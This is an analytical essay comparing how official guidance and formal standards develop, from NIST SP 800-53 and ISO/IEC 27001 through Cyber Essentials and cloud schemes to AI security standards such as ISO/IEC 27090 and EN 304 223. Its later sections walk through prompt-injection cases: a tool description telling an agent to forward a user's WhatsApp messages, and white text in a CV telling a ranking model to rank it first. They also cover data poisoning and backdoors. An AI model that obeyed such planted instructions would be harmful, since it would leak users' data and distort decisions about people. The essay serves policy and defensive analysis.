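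Crosswalks also go out of date. ISO and IEC revised ISO/IEC 27001 in 2013, after NIST had finished the fourth revision of Special Publication 800-53, so NIST had to redo the table. The old table had paired controls on similar topics. For the new table, *Draft Special Publication 800-53, Revision 4, Appendix H* required matched controls to produce an equivalent level of security. The new table became final in January 2015, so for more than a year users had only a crosswalk to a superseded edition. NIST still warns readers not to assume that two controls are equivalent because a table pairs them.

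Even a perfect crosswalk wouldn't make an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate count as a federal authorisation, or the reverse. The certificate covers an organisation's process for managing security, while a federal authorisation is an official's decision to accept the risk of running a particular system. The official can consider the certificate but doesn't have to accept it.

### How much the two overlap

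Kurii and Opirskyy reprint NIST's crosswalk from the fifth revision of SP 800-53 to the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. Of the 298 basic controls, 125 (42%) have a full match in the ISO/IEC standard, 36 have a partial one, and 137 have none. About 20 of the unmatched controls concern privacy, which ISO and IEC cover in a separate standard. Others, such as penetration testing and system monitoring, are central to security. Kurii and Opirskyy note that auditors often check some of the missing items anyway, and they expected the 2022 edition to fill a few of the gaps.

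The overlap looks much smaller when enhancements are counted. According to The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 covers 16.1% of NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, a company's evidence for ISO/IEC 27001 satisfies 163 of 1,014 NIST controls. In the other direction, the same commercial publisher's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 covers 84.9% of ISO 27001:2022* reports that evidence for the NIST controls satisfies 79 of 93 ISO/IEC controls. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 — SP 800-53 Coverage* instead averages how well SP 800-53 covers each of 117 clauses and arrives at 84.5%. Kurii and Opirskyy conclude that SP 800-53 can cover every ISO/IEC control. The exact figures depend on who judges the matches, but SP 800-53 clearly covers much more of ISO/IEC 27001 than the reverse.

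The 16% figure exaggerates the work left for a certified company, because no agency needs all 1,014 controls. For example, NIST left the protection of wireless links against jamming out of all three baselines in the fourth revision. None of these counts measures how much work it takes to comply with both sets of requirements. A company might reuse a policy document in minutes and then spend months on one missing technical control. Public bodies do some of this work too. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology maintains a 29-page table, *NIST 800-53 Rev. 5 Crosswalk* (2022), which lists the NIST controls alongside ISO/IEC 27001, the federal cloud scheme, health-sector rules and other requirements.

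### The Cybersecurity Framework and its ISO/IEC counterparts

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, originally for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. It grouped security outcomes under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Beside each outcome, it listed documents that explain how to achieve it, including ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53. The framework depended on formal standards for much of its detail.

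ISO and IEC responded with two documents. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Cybersecurity and ISO and IEC Standards* (2018), or TR 27103, shows how to use existing standards within a framework that has the same five functions. Hinson (2026), in *ISO/IEC TS 27103 published*, calls the latest version essentially a mapping of NIST's framework to ISO/IEC standards. The second document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Cybersecurity framework development guidelines* (2021), or TS 27110, is for organisations that write frameworks. It presents the five functions as a minimum set of concepts that all frameworks should share. One of its stated principles is to allow several types of framework to exist, so the committee adopted NIST's structure without trying to replace NIST's framework.

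NIST did not plan to replace the standards either. In a paper on the framework's next version, NIST (2023) promised to keep connecting the framework to recognised standards, "but not replacing" them. Users seemed content with this arrangement and mostly wanted better connections, asking NIST for mappings to almost 50 other documents. They also liked the lists of references, but some entries had gone out of date as other bodies revised their texts. NIST therefore decided to move the references online, where it could update them.

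The shared structure ended in February 2024, when version 2.0 of the framework added a sixth function, "govern", which covers how an organisation's leaders set and oversee its security strategy. In March 2025, ISO/IEC confirmed TS 27110 without changes. The decision to revise TR 27103 came in November 2021, but its successor, *Cybersecurity — Guidance on using ISO and IEC standards in a cybersecurity framework*, was not published until February 2026, and its chapter on functions still has only the original five. The main change was to align the text with the 2022 edition of another ISO/IEC standard.

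The practical harm is probably small, because ISO/IEC 27001 already covers leadership extensively and users can map the new function to it. But the documents diverged within two years of a revision, even though both bodies wanted them to be consistent and NIST took part in the ISO work.

### Cyber Essentials

In 2013 the British government asked industry which existing standard it should endorse to help companies defend themselves against simple attacks such as phishing. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *UK Government Publishes Guidance on Submitting Evidence for the Consultation* quotes officials saying it was "not [their] goal to create a new standard", though they did not rule it out.

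In its *Call for Evidence on a Preferred Standard in Cyber Security* (2013), the UK government reported that none of the candidates met its requirements. The ISO/IEC 27000 series, which includes ISO/IEC 27001, had the most support, but it was expensive to implement and too complex for some small firms. Companies could also choose which parts of their business an audit covered, which made audits inconsistent. Two other documents, one for small firms and one used mainly by large companies, were good at improving practice but had few users and little international recognition.

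The government therefore worked with industry on a new, simpler document based on the main ISO/IEC 27000 standards. The Information Security Forum, the industry body behind one of the rejected candidates, was the lead author, and BSI took part because it managed the copyright in the ISO texts. The result, Cyber Essentials, appeared in 2014. It requires five kinds of basic protection, including firewalls, security updates and defences against malware, and a company can get a certificate by having someone check its answers to a questionnaire. Since October 2014, suppliers have needed a certificate for some government contracts.

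The scheme seems to have suited firms that ISO/IEC 27001 did not. Cybersecurity Magazine's *Why aren’t more businesses adopting security standards?* reports that in the second year of a government survey, 25% of businesses met Cyber Essentials and 17% met ISO/IEC 27001. Only 40% met any of the standards in the survey, so a few must have met both. A UK government evaluation cites a 2015 study in which the scheme's technical controls stopped 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities tested. That supports the decision to write a short list of controls, but it doesn't show that small firms would have done worse with a simplified ISO/IEC text.

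Some industries have since connected the two levels. According to *How do you become cyber certified*, a guide from the accountants' institute ICAEW, some sectors accept an audited certificate called IASME Cyber Assurance from small companies in place of ISO/IEC 27001. A company must hold Cyber Essentials before it can apply for the certificate. The texts themselves remain separate, and the arrangement depends on each customer's willingness to accept the substitute.

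### Cloud security

A cloud provider runs much the same service for customers in many countries, so a shared set of rules would save it a lot of repeated auditing. In 2015, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27017, guidance on security controls for cloud services, but governments have kept their own schemes.

The United States started FedRAMP in 2011. It uses baselines drawn from SP 800-53, and a cloud provider generally needs its authorisation to handle federal data. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published C5, its catalogue of cloud security criteria, in 2016. An auditor reports on whether a provider meets the criteria, and since July 2024 German law has generally required such a report for cloud services that process patients' data. France's SecNumCloud borrows much of its structure from ISO/IEC standards, but since 2022 it has limited foreign ownership of providers, to protect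 data from the laws of countries outside the EU. An international committee would struggle to agree on that limit, because it excludes companies from some of the voting countries.

The EU tried to replace its members' cloud security certification schemes with one of its own, and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a first draft in December 2020. The governments could largely agree on technical measures such as firewalls and encryption, but they disagreed about who should be allowed to own cloud providers. France and some other countries wanted the highest level of certification to include protection from foreign law. Others, including the Netherlands, objected that this would exclude American providers. Five years after the first draft, the EU still had not adopted a scheme.

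### Why some texts merged and others did not

The table compares these four cases with the four in which an official text became a formal standard. It covers four possible explanations. It leaves out a fifth, that the outcome depends on what the law refers to, because that can't be recorded as a yes or no.

| Case | Outcome | Government made agencies or suppliers use the official text | Product that a laboratory can test | Sponsor gave up control of its text | Strong pressure from companies selling abroad |
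|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product evaluation | Merged | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Security management | Merged | No | No | Yes | Little |
| Cryptographic modules | Mostly merged | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Consumer devices | Merged | Only three guidelines, after the merger | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| SP 800-53 | Separate | Yes | No | No | Some |
| Cybersecurity Framework | Separate | Yes, for agencies from 2017 | No | No | Some |
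| Cyber Essentials | Separate | For some contracts | No | No | Little |
| Cloud services | Separate | Yes | No | No | Yes |

When some users must follow an official text, as federal agencies must follow NIST's catalogue, it has readers even if no one else accepts it. All four texts that stayed separate had such users at some point. But agencies also had to buy products that met the Orange Book and use cryptographic modules tested against NIST's standard, and both of those texts merged with international ones. Having users who must follow its text makes it easier for a government to keep that text, but the government can still give it up.

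Whether a text covered a testable product matches the outcomes better. Three of the four merged texts dealt with products, and the fourth, the British code on security management, dealt with organisations. None of the separate texts dealt with products. A plausible reason is that a router is the same in Berlin and Boston, so a test result from one city applies in the other, while an organisation's security depends on its staff, its systems and the risks it chooses to accept. AI systems fall between the two groups, because a company can sell the same model to thousands of customers who then connect it to very different data and tools.

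The British code also had the sponsor most willing to give up its text. In general, though, willingness is a weak explanation, because it is hard to observe except by whether the government gave up its text, which is the outcome to be explained. Cyber Essentials is a rare case where willingness can be judged independently. The government had no text of its own to defend and wanted to endorse an existing one, but it still created a separate scheme because the available standards didn't suit small firms.

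Trade pressure helped merge the schemes for evaluating computer products, because vendors were paying for the same evaluation twice. Cloud providers also complain about paying twice, but the schemes for evaluating their services have not merged. Trade pressure therefore seems to work only where governments don't mind which country's companies pass.

Laws and purchasing rules have sometimes kept official guidance separate from formal standards and sometimes brought the two together. Federal rules keep SP 800-53 in use, but they also made an ISO/IEC standard the basis for testing cryptographic modules. In security management, guidance merged with formal standards without a law requiring it. A law's effect is therefore hard to predict without knowing which document it names.

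The explanation that holds up best is that official texts tend to merge with formal standards when they describe a product that companies sell across borders and governments have no strong wish to favour their own suppliers. Three of the merged cases meet both conditions, none of the separate ones do, and the British management code needs its own explanation.

Eight cases can't establish much more than that. The four conditions in the table alone can combine in 16 ways if each is a yes or no, so several other explanations would fit the same eight outcomes. The cases also aren't independent, since NIST or the British government wrote at least one of the official texts in seven of them. And the outcomes depend partly on labelling. NIST replaces so much of the ISO/IEC standard on cryptographic modules that one could call that case separate, and ISO and IEC copied enough of the Cybersecurity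 Framework's structure that one could call it a partial merger. Relabelling those two would nearly erase the pattern, leaving two products among the four merged cases and one among the four separate ones.

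## Whether consensus can keep pace with attacks on AI

Attacks on AI systems may change faster than attacks on routers or encryption hardware, so experience with older security fields can't show whether consensus is too slow for AI. Critics of formal standards have to show both that committees take longer than agencies and that the delay leaves the finished text out of date. ISO/IEC 27090 is the obvious test, since it took about four years and deals only with attacks.

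### The history of ISO/IEC 27090

A working group of SC 27, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on security, started work on the AI security standard in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft on 21 March 2024. The enquiry draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) dates from April 2025, and voting on it closed on 10 July, according to its entry in the Serbian catalogue. The project had reached the final-draft stage by 20 February 2026, according to *AI security standard at FDIS*, a post on ISO27001security by the consultancy IsecT. The German edition of the final draft (ISO/IEC, 2026) is dated June.

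| Stage | Dates | Months (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, up to the end of comments on the committee draft | 2022 to 21 March 2024 | 14–26 |
| Revision before the enquiry | March 2024 to April 2025 | 13 |
| Enquiry | April to 10 July 2025 | 3 |
| Revision and preparation of the final draft | July 2025 to June 2026 | 11 |
| Final vote and publication | June to 14 October 2026 | 4 |

The committee spent little of this time voting. At today's default lengths, the ballots and comment periods total 38 weeks, less than a fifth of the shortest estimate for the whole project. The committee spent the rest writing, answering comments and preparing texts for circulation.

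The committee spent some of this time deciding what the standard should cover. The committee draft covered "threats and failures" in AI systems. By the enquiry, the committee had changed this to threats and compromises specific to AI, which puts less focus on systems that fail without an attacker. The committee probably made technical changes after the enquiry too, because it could normally have skipped the final vote if it hadn't. That doesn't explain why the final draft took 11 months.

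ISO/IEC 27090 took roughly 37 to 49 months to reach the approval stage. Under the current 36-month limit it would have needed an extension, unless some of the work in 2022 counted as preliminary.

### Elapsed times compared

The comparison with other documents depends heavily on when the count starts. The table gives more than one starting point for documents with several plausible ones, and counts unfinished work up to 5 December 2026.

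| Document | Counted from | Counted to | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Start of the committee's work, some time in 2022 | Publication, 14 October 2026 | 45–57 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | First draft open to the public, April 2025 | Publication, 14 October 2026 | 18 |
| UK code to EN 304 223 | Draft code opened for comment, 15 May 2024 | Adoption by ETSI, 8 December 2025 | 19 |
| UK code to EN 304 223 | Publication of the code, 31 January 2025 | Adoption by ETSI, 8 December 2025 | 10 |
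| prEN 18282 | Start of the project, 5 November 2024 | Unfinished | 25 so far |
| prEN 18282 | Start of the enquiry, 7 May 2026 | Unfinished | 7 so far |
| NIST taxonomy, first edition | First public draft, 30 October 2019 | Final text, 4 January 2024 | 50 |
| NIST taxonomy, first edition | Replacement draft, 8 March 2023 | Final text, 4 January 2024 | 10 |
| NIST taxonomy, second edition | Previous edition, 4 January 2024 | Final text, 24 March 2025 | 15 |
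| NIST taxonomy, third edition | Previous edition, 24 March 2025 | Still a draft | 20 so far |

The range for ISO/IEC 27090 runs from 45 full months, if work started on 31 December 2022, to 57, if it started on 1 January 2022.

NIST's 50 months for its first edition run from the first public draft, so they exclude the time that Tabassi and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation MITRE, spent writing that draft. By the same count, ISO/IEC 27090 took slightly less time than the British and European route, but its committee had worked on the text for more than two years before its first public draft.

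Public comment also slows agencies down. NIST left its 2023 draft open for more than six months, over twice as long as an ISO/IEC enquiry. NIST chose the long period to encourage wide participation, according to Mitchell's *NIST closes comment period on draft report addressing ‘adversarial machine learning’* (2023).

NIST's advantage in speed is clearer in later editions. It took 15 months to produce the second edition of its taxonomy, updating and restructuring the section on generative AI. ETSI took more than four years to revise its standard for consumer devices, and ISO and IEC replaced TR 27103, their document on cybersecurity frameworks, after eight years. But agencies can also be slow to revise, as NIST was with its standard for cryptographic modules.

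Publishing online lets NIST correct a document within days, though it doesn't always do so. Eight days after releasing the 2025 taxonomy by Hamin and colleagues, it uploaded a new version that updated the author affiliations and improved the figure descriptions for blind readers. That June, it reported an error in the text but left the correction for a future update or revision.

### Attacks on agents as a test of age

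ISO/IEC 27090 seems to cover agents less than NIST's draft taxonomy from the following month does. The outline in IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* includes an annex on federated machine learning, in which several organisations or devices train a shared model without pooling their data, but no annex on agents. IsecT's partial list of the attacks the standard covers also includes none specific to agents.

The European Standard, EN 304 223, is ten months older. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says it addresses both existing and emerging risks. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* highlights data poisoning, model obfuscation and indirect prompt injection among the threats in the standard.

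Three attacks on agents show how well these categories have lasted.

The first attack dates from April 2025, the month of ISO/IEC 27090's enquiry draft. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Invariant Labs attacked an agent connected to WhatsApp through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking agents to tools. They added a second tool that appeared to supply a random fact each day. They then changed its description, which the agent reads to learn how to use the tool. The new description contained instructions to send the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number. Asking the user for permission did not help, because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool.

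Attackers have since begun planting malicious configuration files that an agent loads each time it starts, so one successful attack affects many sessions. SmarterArticles, citing the security company Check Point, also reports that detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026.

The most recent attack targets agents that write code. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026) showed that an attacker can make such an agent run the attacker's commands on a developer's computer. The attacker can do this by tampering with the data used in the later stages of training, or with a saved copy of a model that others download.

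All three attacks fit classes that the standards already cover. The first two are forms of indirect prompt injection, and the third is a form of poisoning. ISO and IEC evidently added to their text while drafting it, since a project that began in 2022 ended up covering prompt injection. But a security team that knows only the general class may not think to check whether a tool's description has changed since somebody approved it.

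The standards committee could have added the WhatsApp attack, which became public at least ten months before the final-draft stage closed the text to technical changes. No process could have included the coding attack in a document published in October. Microsoft's researchers described the coding attack three days after NIST released its draft, so the draft probably omits it too, although NIST can still add it before the final version.

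American guidance has also been late on agents. In December 2025, NIST released its draft profile on AI and cybersecurity. Melissa Ruzzi, director of AI at the security company AppOmni, complained that the profile had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another or an agent uses other AI tools (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure agents, and described its 2025 taxonomy as covering attacks on machine learning generally (Federal Register, 2026).

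### Requirements that last and defences that don't

In the same request, NIST distinguished between established security practices and newer defences for agents. The established practices include least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires, and zero trust, which means checking every request, even those from inside the organisation's network. The newer defences include an instruction hierarchy, which makes a model prioritise its operator's instructions over text from other sources, and agent designs in which a trusted model controls what the agent does.

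Committees can safely write established practices into a standard that will last for years. Newer defences are harder to standardise because attackers are still finding ways around them and developers are still changing them.

Most proposals for securing agents belong to the first group. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies to NIST's request for information. The most common proposals included least privilege, a separate identity for each agent with limited credentials, monitoring with a way to undo an agent's actions, and more human oversight where the risks are higher. Respondents also wanted a profile or overlay specifically for agents. They seem to need help applying familiar principles to a new kind of system more than they need new ones.

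Most requirements in EN 304 223 should last as attacks change. The specification it is based on includes principles such as evaluating threats, tracking and protecting assets, and enabling human responsibility, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. ETSI also requires developers and operators to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function. This requirement applies to an agent with access to a mailbox, regardless of the attacker's method.

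The provision would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, though. An agent that manages someone's messages needs permission to read and send them, and the attacker misused those permissions. A model poisoned before its release would also pass a check against the cryptographic hashes that ETSI requires developers to publish. These requirements give attackers fewer ways in and limit the damage they can do, but engineers still need more specific and recent advice.

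The draft standard for the EU's AI Act, prEN 18282, sets what CEN-CENELEC describe as objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal, instead of prescribing every defence. This is meant to keep the standard from becoming outdated. If the criteria work, a company could replace an old defence with a better one without waiting for a new edition. Their success depends largely on whether two auditors would judge the same defence in the same way.

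### Faster routes and their price

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI Act standards, which they wanted ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts already active in the joint committee, JTC 21, to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would see each draft for information and final comments, and the public enquiry would go ahead as usual. If the enquiry's outcome was positive, the formal vote could be skipped. JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing as soon as the first was published.

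The measures adopted by CEN and CENELEC save time by publishing a standard before the committee has dealt with the objections to it. A company might have to build its system to a clause that the committee already expects to change, then pay to change the system a year or two later. Users of the security management standard ISO/IEC 17799 had a similar problem. CEN and CENELEC call the measures temporary and say they had to balance timely delivery against inclusiveness, transparency and consensus.

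Despite the measures, prEN 18282 reached the enquiry almost seven months after the boards' decision and will probably not be ready by the end of 2026. CEN and CENELEC did not name the six delayed drafts in their announcement, so prEN 18282 may not be one of them. Its Lithuanian catalogue entry still includes a formal vote.

Technical specifications are a simpler way to publish early. ETSI completed the specification based on the British code on 15 April 2025, less than 11 weeks after the code appeared. The nearly identical European Standard took almost eight months longer because it needed national approval, but a company that needed only guidance could have started using the specification in April.

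ISO and IEC could likewise have published a version of their 2024 committee draft as a technical specification by the end of that year, almost two years before the standard. If the draft already contained advice on prompt injection and poisoning, readers would have received it sooner, though the specification would have had a scope that the committee later decided to change.

Another approach is to keep the standard general and put the details in separate guides. ETSI describes its specification as a set of high-level principles and provisions, and its committee can update the accompanying guides without a vote by national organisations. This suits a field where the principles last longer than the defences, but it works only if the committee keeps the guides up to date. Auditors may also give the guides less weight than the standard because fewer people had to agree to them.

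ISO and IEC can also revise ISO/IEC 27090 early. If the revision began immediately and took half as long as the first edition, the second edition would appear in late 2028 or early 2029. NIST could have published another edition or two of its taxonomy by then.

### What slowness buys

In ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, IsecT calls the ISO process a "sausage machine" that takes three or more years while risks and controls change daily. But it also points out that ISO builds on its standards after publication, keeping the good parts and dropping the worst, and that the best standards stabilise markets and win wide acceptance.

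A stable standard is most valuable to companies that have paid to comply with it. Makers of cryptographic modules, for example, would have struggled with a standard revised every 15 months. Buyers and auditors also need a fixed text to cite in contracts and certificates.

The argument is weaker for ISO/IEC 27090, which only gives guidance, so few companies would have to repeat an expensive audit if ISO and IEC revised it every year. It also covers the part of AI security that changes fastest, which is how particular attacks work and how to detect them. EN 304 223 contains more lasting requirements that companies can be tested against, yet ETSI completed it much faster. It would have been more useful to readers to publish the description of attacks quickly and revise it often, and to give the requirements the longer review.

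### Measuring the delay

The time from the first public demonstration of a new class of attack to the first finished document that covers it is a better measure of pace than the age of a project. Researchers demonstrated indirect prompt injection in February 2023. NIST's taxonomy covered it about ten months later, in January 2024. The British code named it after 23 months, and EN 304 223 after 33. ISO/IEC 27090, which covers prompt injection, came out almost 44 months after the demonstration.

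Those figures favour NIST, but they cover only one class of attack, and NIST happened to be close to releasing a new draft when that attack appeared. The same comparison can be made for attacks on agents once NIST finishes its new edition and ETSI, ISO and IEC revise their standards.

But naming an attack doesn't protect anyone, so investigators would also have to compare real incidents with the documents the victims followed. If most attackers got in because organisations had ignored requirements already in EN 304 223, such as limiting permissions, faster publication would have prevented little. The critics would have a much stronger case if victims had met the standard and still lost data to techniques that up-to-date guidance already explained how to stop.

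## Whether the documents ask for the same things

The difference in pace would matter less if a company were equally well protected whichever document it followed. Five are worth comparing: NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, EN 304 223, ISO/IEC 27090, the draft AI Act standard prEN 18282, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks, along with the control overlays that NIST has yet to publish. They describe mostly the same attacks, but they are written for different readers and differ in how much they recommend or require.

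| Text | Audience | Scope | Force | Ordinary security included | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA guidelines (2023) | Mainly providers of AI systems | All machine learning | Descriptions of good practice, without "shall" | Partly | No |
| EN 304 223 (2025) | Developers, system operators and data custodians | AI models and systems intended for deployment | "Shall" and "should" | Yes | Possible; TS 104 216 covers assessment |
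| ISO/IEC 27090 (2026) | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Attacks specific to AI | Guidance | Only as background | Unsuitable |
| prEN 18282 (draft, 2026) | Providers of high-risk systems | Security risks specific to AI | Requirements, once final | No | Designed to support conformity with the AI Act |
| NIST taxonomy (2025) | Researchers and practitioners | Attacks on machine learning, and defences | Description only | No | No |
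| NIST overlays (unfinished) | Users of SP 800-53 | Five uses of AI | Selected controls | Yes | Assessors could check the controls |

NCSC and CISA describe an organisation that already follows their advice, one that is, for example, "confident that the task at hand is most appropriately addressed using AI". An auditor can't measure that confidence, though the statement could start a useful discussion. The European draft may still change before publication, which CEN-CENELEC list for 12 January 2027.

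### Data poisoning

Suppose a company builds a tool that ranks job applications, a use that the AI Act treats as high-risk. The company trains the tool partly on public web pages about qualifications. An attacker buys a lapsed domain that hosts some of these pages and rewrites them so that the model learns to favour graduates of a fake college.

NCSC and CISA's "Guidelines for secure AI system development" mentions data poisoning in its introduction and later advises "appropriate checks and sanitisation" of data. It also advises companies to document their data sources and publish cryptographic hashes of their datasets. A hash would reveal tampering after a company had collected web pages for a dataset, but not if an attacker had rewritten the pages before then. The guidelines don't explain how to spot those rewritten pages.

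EN 304 223 makes the checks compulsory and requires developers to repeat them when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. It doesn't specify the checks either. Its requirement to record the sources of public data is more useful, because ETSI expects developers to discover poisoning after training, if at all.

However, ETSI recommends recording each page's address and the time of collection but doesn't require it. The time matters here because the pages were harmless until the domain changed hands. A company that had recorded only the address couldn't tell which version it had used. An auditor could confirm that the company kept records and ran some checks, but would have no agreed way to decide whether the checks were good enough.

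ISO/IEC 27090 explains how the attack works, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an annex also matches attacks to the stages of a system's life and the assets at risk. The annex could help the company decide when to check its sources. But the standard is only guidance, so an auditor couldn't fail the company for ignoring it.

The draft AI Act standard from CEN-CENELEC would give an auditor the most to examine. It has about two pages on measures against data poisoning and separately covers model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component. It also has sections on testing a system's resistance to poisoning and on the criteria for accepting the results. The company would have to list its defences and produce evidence that they worked. If it had substituted another technique, as the draft allows, the auditor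 would have to judge its justification.

NIST's taxonomy distinguishes poisoning that degrades a whole model, poisoning that changes its answers to a few inputs, and backdoors, which take effect when an input contains a trigger. Here the sham college's name could be the trigger. The taxonomy describes defences such as filtering the training data and discusses their limits, but it doesn't specify which ones the company should use, although the overlays could.

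### Indirect prompt injection

A job applicant could attack the same tool more easily by adding an instruction to their CV for the model to rank it first, in white text that a recruiter wouldn't notice.

NCSC and CISA mention prompt injection but don't distinguish the indirect form. Their most relevant advice is to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger and, where necessary, add fail-safes outside the AI. They also recommend logging inputs and suggest that monitoring could include detecting adversarial inputs. The company could do all of this and still have a model that follows instructions in the CV.

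ETSI names indirect prompt injection in the introduction to EN 304 223, but not in any of the provisions. The nearest requirements are to design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" and to limit a system's permissions on other systems. ETSI also recommends checking that a model's outputs don't give operators or end-users unintended influence over the system. The applicant is neither an operator nor an end-user, so a company could follow that recommendation fully and still miss the attack.

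ISO/IEC 27090 includes prompt injection among the threats it covers, again as guidance. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 gives documents as an example in its definition of indirect prompt injection, so the CV fits that definition exactly. But it has separate sections on measures and testing only for poisoning, not for injection, so testers would have to include injection in general adversarial testing or red teaming.

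NIST classifies indirect prompt injection by whether the attacker wants to disrupt the system, corrupt its output or extract information. The white text is an attempt to corrupt the output. NIST's taxonomy also describes defences, including training models to resist injected instructions and filtering their inputs, but warns that these do not offer complete protection.

The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, similarly warns that developers may never be able to prevent the attack completely. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form. Programmers can stop it by making the database treat everything in the form as data. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, because it processes both as one stream of text. The NCSC therefore advises developers to make the attack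 less likely to succeed and to limit the harm when it does.

This makes "withstand" hard to audit. If it means that no attack may succeed, nobody who lets a language model read strangers' documents can comply. ETSI evidently doesn't intend this, since it acknowledges elsewhere in the standard that AI systems will remain riskier even with controls in place. CEN-CENELEC's draft is more explicit. It aims for appropriate resilience and gives no guarantee against every attack, so auditors have to decide how much resilience is appropriate.

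It is easier to write a testable requirement about what the system can do after an attacker has fooled the model. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* advises developers to assume that some injections will get past training and filters. It adds that an attacker needs three things to steal data this way, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": a way to feed text to the model, a model with access to sensitive data, and a way for the system to send data out.

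An auditor could check whether the recruitment tool can read an applicant's CV, open other applicants' files and send email. The tool has to read CVs, but the company could block either of the other two abilities. That would prevent this kind of leak even if the model didn't recognise the attack.

Neither would stop the white text from moving the applicant up the ranking. The company needs another safeguard for that, such as a recruiter who compares the ranking with the CVs. ETSI only recommends designing systems for human oversight, but if a company relies on oversight to control a risk, it must maintain technical measures that make the oversight work.

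### Words that passed from the guidelines into the standard

EN 304 223 is similar in content to the guidelines, although the grammar differs. NCSC and CISA describe an organisation that can "track, authenticate, version control and secure" its assets, and ETSI requires this in almost the same words. ETSI also copies the guidelines' advice on protecting a system from attacks through an API, the interface that other programs use to reach it, but makes it a requirement. It makes some other advice a recommendation, such as treating a major update as a new version of the model.

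The AI Exchange maps the NCSC and CISA guidelines, and the British code based on them, to its own controls. It concludes that the code mostly adds principles 10 and 13, which cover communication with users and the disposal of data and models.

This understates the overlap, because the guidelines already told providers to explain where and how they might use, access or store users' data. They gave the same two examples as the standard: retraining a model on the data, and letting employees or partners review it. They also mention decommissioning, though only briefly. The crosswalk doesn't match the guidelines' section on incident management with any principle, although principle 6 in EN 304 223 requires an incident plan. The crosswalk compares headings, but much of the shared text is under different headings.

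West, Hubbard and Friedman, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, found a gap in the literature on comparing technical controls. They compared ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, and found significant common ground in how the three approach risk. But all three deal with managing or testing AI in general, so their agreement doesn't show how much the five texts about attacks overlap.

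### Shared and competing definitions

The enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 27090 defines data poisoning as an attacker manipulating training data "to affect" a system's behaviour. CEN-CENELEC changed "to affect" to "affecting" when it adapted the definition. Under a literal reading, only the ISO/IEC wording covers failed attempts, though the editors may just have been tidying the sentence.

The difference between the two European texts is larger. ETSI limits data poisoning to malicious data in training datasets, while CEN-CENELEC include data that a system uses or retrieves while running. If an attacker plants a false document in a company's knowledge base and a chatbot later retrieves it, only CEN-CENELEC would call this data poisoning. If the document also contains hidden instructions, it fits CEN-CENELEC's definition of indirect prompt injection too. A company that reported such an incident under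 both standards might have to classify it in two ways.

Existing standards help where the law doesn't define a term. ETSI and CEN-CENELEC define "inference" in identical words, which CEN-CENELEC credit to ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI. But they define "AI system" differently. ETSI defines it as an engineered system with "human-defined objectives", while CEN-CENELEC follow the AI Act, which allows objectives to be explicit or implicit.

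The Act also seems to have given "control" an unusual meaning. CEN-CENELEC use the word for measures that limit or manage the consequences of an attack over time, and have separate terms for prevention and detection. NIST uses it for safeguards of every kind. A filter that blocks malicious inputs is therefore a control in SP 800-53 but not in prEN 18282. Any crosswalk between the two will have to account for this, because entries with the same label may refer to different kinds of measures.

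### The same people in several rooms

Some of the similarity comes from shared authorship. The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to AI security that volunteers update continuously. It reports contributing 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and another 70 to prEN 18282, through formal partnerships with the standards bodies. Its founder, Rob van der Veer, works on both standards and co-edits the European one.

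Van der Veer told OWASP's board in February 2025 that both projects had received the Exchange's security framework (*OWASP's role in standardization*, 2025). The European working group had approved its text, and the Commission and EU countries had begun reviewing it on 7 February, 15 months before the public enquiry.

These are the contributors' own accounts, and van der Veer was proposing a publicity campaign in the same message. The page count is also a poor measure of influence. The European draft is about 55 pages long, including annexes, so the committee must have condensed or left out part of a 70-page contribution. Still, the Exchange describes its overview of essential threats and controls as completely aligned with both standards, which would be hard to achieve if the committees had taken different approaches.

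The British texts are also connected to the OWASP AI Exchange, which lists John Sotiropoulos, who wrote the implementation guide for Britain's AI security code, as a former liaison to several institutes. The Exchange also names 17 people who reviewed the AI Act standard in the summer of 2026. Nine were based in the United States, including an OpenAI employee. ETSI cites the Exchange too, so its material was available for use in all three standards.

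Official guidance and formal standards can converge without either adopting the other's text, because both can borrow from the same outside source. This makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right, since if the Exchange's contributors overlooked an attack, several committees could easily overlook it too.

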